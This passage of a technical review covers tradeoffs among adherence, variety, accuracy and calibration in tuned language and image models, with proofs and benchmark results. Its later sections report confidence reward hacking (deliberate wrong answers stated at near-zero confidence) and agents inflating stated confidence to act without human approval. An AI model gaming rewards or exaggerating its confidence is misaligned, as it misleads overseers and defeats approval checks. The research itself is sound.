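The extra variety helped on the hardest school mathematics problems, where the method solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a raised temperature, with 128 attempts at each problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On multiple-choice questions, moderate values of α/β lowered ECE below even that of the supervised model the training started from, with about the same accuracy as DPO. A user can't adjust α after training, so each new point on the curve takes another training run.

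### Correcting the reward model's taste

D²-Align leaves the objective alone and tries to remove the reward model's bias towards glossy pictures. Because adding "realistic" to a prompt lowers a glossy image's HPS score, Chen and colleagues learn a vector $b$ that does a similar job inside the reward model. HPS converts the prompt into an embedding $e$ and compares it with the image's embedding. D²-Align replaces $e$ with

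$$\tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-),\qquad e_\pm=\mathrm{normalise}(e\pm b)$$

where ω is greater than 1 and exaggerates the shift. In the first stage, the image model stays frozen while training adjusts $b$ to give its pictures high scores. In the second stage, $b$ stays fixed and the image model trains on the corrected score. The method probably works because the first stage teaches the reward to accept the untuned model's range of styles, which leaves less to gain from gloss.

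The best evidence for it is a comparison between D²-Align and the Flow-GRPO model trained on HPS and CLIP. The two have the same scores on HPS and on GenEval, which neither used in training, but D²-Align's style coverage is almost twice as high. D²-Align also needed fewer steps to pass a score that the GRPO methods took more than 250 steps to reach. But Chen and colleagues measured variety on their own benchmark and tested each system at only one setting. The correction is also specific to one reward model's embeddings, so a developer who switches reward models would have to learn a new vector.

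Passaro and colleagues' distribution-based regularisation takes a different approach and scores whole sets of images. It preserved more variety than a KL penalty at the same GenEval score, but the model still lost about a third of the variety it had before tuning.

### Changing the data

Changing the reward can't restore variety that a language model lost in supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning began. Two methods from Springer and colleagues prevent some of that loss. One widens the range of topics in the data. The other, annotation-based training, keeps the model's choice of subject close to what it learned in pretraining. Their training runs stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so a later round of DPO or reinforcement learning could still reduce variety.

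## Are any of the tradeoffs fundamental?

Suppose half of a base model's outputs for a prompt are acceptable, and a developer discards the rest. Adherence is then perfect. Each remaining output becomes twice as likely, so their relative probabilities don't change. The KL divergence from the base model is the natural logarithm of this factor of two, or about 0.69 nats.

If a share $a$ of the outputs is acceptable, the cost is $\log(1/a)$, which is 2.3 nats for 10% and 4.6 nats for 1%. No other way of giving only acceptable outputs costs less. Call the base model $\pi$ and the filtered model $\pi_{\mathrm{good}}$. For any distribution $q$ over the acceptable outputs,

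$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,\pi]=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{good}}]+\log\frac{1}{a}$$

The KL divergence on the right is zero only when $q$ is the filtered model, so every other choice costs more.

Perfect adherence only requires a model to lose the variety among its unacceptable outputs, and removing those outputs sometimes increases overall variety. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer half the time and each of ten acceptable answers 5% of the time. Removing the wrong answer raises the effective number of different outputs, measured as the exponential of the entropy, from 6.3 to 10. But if the prompt is "What is 7 × 8? Reply with the number only", only one output is acceptable, so perfect adherence leaves no variety.

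Filtering has practical limits. It needs a reliable way to recognise acceptable outputs, and it can't supply good outputs that the base model never produces. If 1% of outputs are acceptable, the developer needs 100 attempts on average to get one.

The calculation is a reason to sort tradeoffs by their cause. Some follow from the definitions of the two measures, so no model could avoid them. Others come from limits on what a learner can infer from its data, and different data may remove them. The rest come from current training methods. If one model does better than another on both measures, the other model's loss was avoidable. For example, Passaro and colleagues found that image models with the same GenEval score kept very different amounts of variety, and some of Hu and colleagues' merged models were more accurate than either of the models they were merged from.

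### Conflicts between the measures themselves

Accuracy and calibration can conflict when researchers measure confidence by repeated sampling. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30%. A model that always gives the likelier answer is right 70% of the time, but its samples all agree, so its measured confidence is 100%. A model that gives the answers in proportion to their chances has the correct measured confidence, 70% in the likelier answer, but a single sample is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). No model can have both the higher single-sample accuracy and the correct measured confidence. A user can still get 70% accuracy and correct confidence by taking the most common of many samples from the second model, or by using the first model if it accurately states its confidence in words.

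A better-known conflict comes from image restoration, the task of recovering a picture from a blurred, noisy or incomplete copy. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) compare two goals, low distortion and high perceptual quality. Distortion is the average difference between the restored picture and the original. Perceptual quality depends on how closely the distribution of restored pictures matches that of natural ones. They prove that if the damaged copy doesn't determine the original, lowering the allowed distortion either worsens the best achievable perceptual quality or leaves it unchanged. The result holds for any measure of distortion.

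To see why, suppose a single pixel is missing from the copy. The original was black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and nothing in the copy helps to tell which. The table gives the Wasserstein-2 distance from real pixels, which is the root-mean-square amount by which the outputs would have to move to match the real distribution.

| Restored pixel | Average squared error | Distance from real pixels |
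|---|---|---|
| Always mid-grey (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Dark or light grey at random (0.25 or 0.75) | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Black or white at random (0 or 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

Grey is the safest guess, but no real pixel in this example is grey. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the general formula for these two measures. If $D^*$ is the lowest possible squared error and $P^*$ is the distance from real images at that error, the lowest error at distance $P$ is

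$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

All three rows of the table lie on this curve. Perfect perceptual quality doubles the squared error here, and Blau and Michaeli prove that it never has to increase the error by more than that. They also compared 16 algorithms for enlarging images and found that none scored well on both error and perceptual quality.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to text-to-image generation, because a prompt has no original image to recover. Any good picture of a cat on a sofa satisfies a request for one. Adherence is closer to consistency in image restoration. A restored picture is consistent if damaging it in the same way as the original would produce the same damaged copy. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the damage involves no randomness, exactly one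 method achieves both perfect consistency and perfect perceptual quality. It samples from all the originals that could have produced the copy, in proportion to how often each occurs.

The equivalent for a prompt would be to sample from all the real pictures that match it. Adherence and realism would both be perfect, and the pictures would have to vary unless only one matched. This is an analogy, because the theorem requires each picture to have exactly one damaged copy, while a photograph can have many suitable captions. But if each picture either matches the prompt or doesn't, the filtering calculation gives the same result without the theorem. The conflict returns when a test compares the output with one particular picture, such as the photograph a caption originally described.

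Ohayon and colleagues also give an extreme example of outputs that look varied across inputs but never vary for the same input. The toy problem was to estimate a point's vertical position in a disc from its horizontal position. One method used a fixed curve that zigzagged so sharply that tiny changes in the input changed the answer greatly. Its precision and recall were almost perfect on 1,000 samples.

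### Learning from valid examples alone

A developer who can recognise bad outputs can filter them out. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a learner that sees only good outputs, called valid strings here. The learner knows that the valid strings form one of a list of candidate sets, called languages, but not which one. It has two goals: never produce an invalid string, and be able to produce every valid string it hasn't yet seen.

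These goals can conflict even with integers. Suppose the valid set is either all integers or all integers from some minimum upwards, and the lowest example so far is −7. A learner that outputs −8 makes a mistake if −7 is the minimum, but a learner that never goes below −7 misses infinitely many valid numbers if there is no minimum. More valid examples may lower the lowest number seen, but they can never rule out a minimum just below it. The learner can avoid mistakes by giving only numbers larger than those it has seen, but then it gives up coverage.

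Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no learner in a broad class can achieve both goals, even with unlimited examples, unless some algorithm could eventually identify the right language from valid examples. Classic results show that such identification is impossible for most interesting lists of languages. The class covers every generator that writes one token at a time, which includes current language models. But a learner that only has to avoid invalid strings can succeed for any list of languages, and its chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

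A learner can achieve both goals if it also sees invalid examples. In the number problem, learning that −20 is invalid proves that a minimum exists, and further examples then locate it. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this holds for any list of candidates, and they take it as theoretical support for human feedback after pretraining.

The goals are far stricter than a developer needs. A model fails if it gives any probability to even one invalid string or leaves out even one valid string. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to a learner that may miss a finite number of valid strings, if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. But these results don't determine how often a model must err or how much variety it must lose. Kalavasis and colleagues also cite later work by Kleinberg and Wei, which gives an algorithm that eventually makes no mistakes and still covers a substantial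 part of the language.

The theorem is also a poor explanation for narrowing during preference tuning, because the model does learn from bad examples at that stage. But a rejected reply in preference data is often acceptable, only less popular than the chosen one. Training against it teaches the model to avoid valid text, whereas the theorem's invalid examples would only mark the boundary of what is valid.

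### Must a calibrated base model make things up?

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate how often base models make errors. They consider arbitrary facts that no rule could predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. If many such facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. A model whose probabilities match the real distribution must therefore make new statements at about the same rate. It can't distinguish true ones from false ones, and far more of the possible new statements are false, so nearly all the new statements it makes will be false.

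With at least 99% probability over training sets, their bound is

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;s-m-\frac{300\,F}{H}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the share of facts that appear exactly once, $m$ is the model's miscalibration, $F$ is the number of true facts, $H$ is the number of possible false statements and $n$ is the number of training examples. If half the lunch facts appear once and the other terms are small, a calibrated model will make up about half its statements about lunches.

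The bound assumes that the training data contains no errors, which favors the model. Its other assumptions are restrictive, since each document contains at most one fact, there are no prompts, and statements missing from the data must on average be equally likely to be true. The bound doesn't explain errors on facts that appear many times, or on arithmetic, which follows rules. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the framework also counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents could produce it. A true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia.

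Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. But they stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models, because a system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" avoids them.

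Such a system must be miscalibrated by their definition, but it need not be miscalibrated as measured by expected calibration error (ECE). They call an output likely if the model gives it more than a certain probability, then compare how often likely outputs occur in the model's own text and in the training data. Suppose the training data always gives a birthday, but a model knows only half of them. It states those with full confidence and says "I don't know" to the rest. Likely outputs then make up all of the model's text but only half of the training data, so its miscalibration is 0.5. Its ECE on the questions it answers is 0, because every birthday it states is right. Removing errors may thus require the model to depart from the training distribution without making its confidence less trustworthy.

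Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain after post-training to how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should abstain, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average.

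### Can one reward teach accuracy and calibration?

Rewarding only correctness often leaves models overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that adding a reward for calibration creates a fundamental conflict, because a change that improves one goal works against the other. The proof compares the gradients of the two goals, assuming that the model is overconfident and that its more confident outputs tend to be right more often. Under these assumptions, making correct outputs more likely also raises average confidence, whereas better calibration requires lowering it.

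But the gradient calculation treats the accuracy that the model's confidence should match as constant, although training changes it. Suppose training moves 10% of the probability from a wrong answer with 80% confidence to a right one with 95% confidence. Average confidence rises by 1.5 points, but accuracy rises by 10, so the gap shrinks by 8.5 points. Confidence can never rise by more than accuracy in such a move, because confidence lies between 0 and 1. So the two goals don't conflict here if calibration means closing the gap between average confidence and accuracy. And even where gradients conflict at one point in training, a model that is good at both may still exist.

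Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove that a simple reward has such an optimum. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting confidence $q=p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Choosing a less likely answer or misreporting confidence therefore doesn't increase the expected reward.

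Not every reward for honest confidence has this property. Under the logarithmic score, a model with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get almost 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found cases of it when they trained models on ordinary datasets. They show that the Brier score avoids this problem only if its weight is no greater than that of the reward for correctness. At twice the weight, a model with a 25% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.125, so a deliberate error would score higher.

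Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to confidence targets. Averaging a test's score over many targets, instead of using just one, gives a reward that favours both accuracy and honest confidence. If the average puts more weight on the lower targets, it can give Damani and colleagues' reward, up to a constant factor.

In Damani and colleagues' own tests, their method (RLCR) improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, while adding the Brier term gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On six tests from other areas, the Brier term lowered average ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still far from perfect calibration.

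*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports a larger tradeoff. It proposes a remedy, DCPO, in which the model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. Correctness determines the updates for the reasoning tokens, and calibration determines those for the confidence tokens. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
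| GRPO, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4 | 0.248 |
| GRPO, confidence stated in words | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3 | 0.258 |

RLCR is almost four points less accurate than GRPO, but the difference is only 0.9 points when the GRPO model also has to state its confidence. Comparing DCPO with and without separate updates gives better evidence that mixing the two rewards can hurt. But several of the tests have few problems, and the table gives no confidence intervals.

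DCPO also has a theoretical weakness. It rewards the model according to the absolute difference between its confidence and a target, which Tan and colleagues point out isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and can't tell which answers are right. If the target were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model would earn the most reward by reporting 100% confidence. DCPO reduces this problem by using a target that mixes each answer's correctness with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. With equal weights, the best confidence to report would still be 85%.

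The conflict between accuracy and calibration thus seems to come from particular rewards and training procedures. But neither RLCR nor DCPO is designed to protect variety. The answer most likely to be right maximizes Damani and colleagues' expected reward, so a model could reach the maximum by giving the same answer every time.

### When confidence decides whether a model may act

Stated confidence is harder to keep honest when something else depends on it. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that states its confidence before it acts and may proceed without human approval if that confidence is high enough. They prove that the agent can't always combine choosing the most useful action, reporting its true chance of success and acting without approval.

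Suppose the threshold is 90%, and on some tasks the most useful action has a 70% chance of success. An honest report of 70% falls below the threshold, so the agent can ask for permission, inflate its report, or choose a safer but less useful action that it can honestly rate at 90%. This conflict follows from the definitions, and it disappears if the most useful action always meets the threshold.

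The theorem also requires the stated confidence to be right on every individual task, which is much stricter than a low ECE. Suppose half the tasks have a 99% chance of success and half have 85%. An agent that reports 92% every time has an ECE of 0 and clears the threshold on every task. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility disappears under this weaker definition of calibration, but reply that the reports would then be useless for deciding which tasks need a human, which is the threshold's purpose.

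A separate result is that an agent can have an incentive to exaggerate the probabilities it reports, depending on how developers reward it. Under the Brier score, an agent that believes 70% but reports 90% loses 0.2², or 0.04 points, on average. If the higher report wins approval worth more than 0.04 points, the agent does better by exaggerating. When approval increases gradually with the report instead of at a sharp threshold, the size of the exaggeration is roughly proportional to the value of approval relative to the weight on calibration. The exaggeration can also be hard to detect. By the paper's formula, about 2,400 observed outcomes would be enough to detect an exaggeration of five percentage points with error rates of 5%.

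This incentive exists only if training rewards approval. Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, commitment and role separation. Both preserve the useful action and the honest report, but under either one the agent won't always act alone. Ordinary chat has no approval threshold, but Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. This bias creates a similar incentive to exaggerate.
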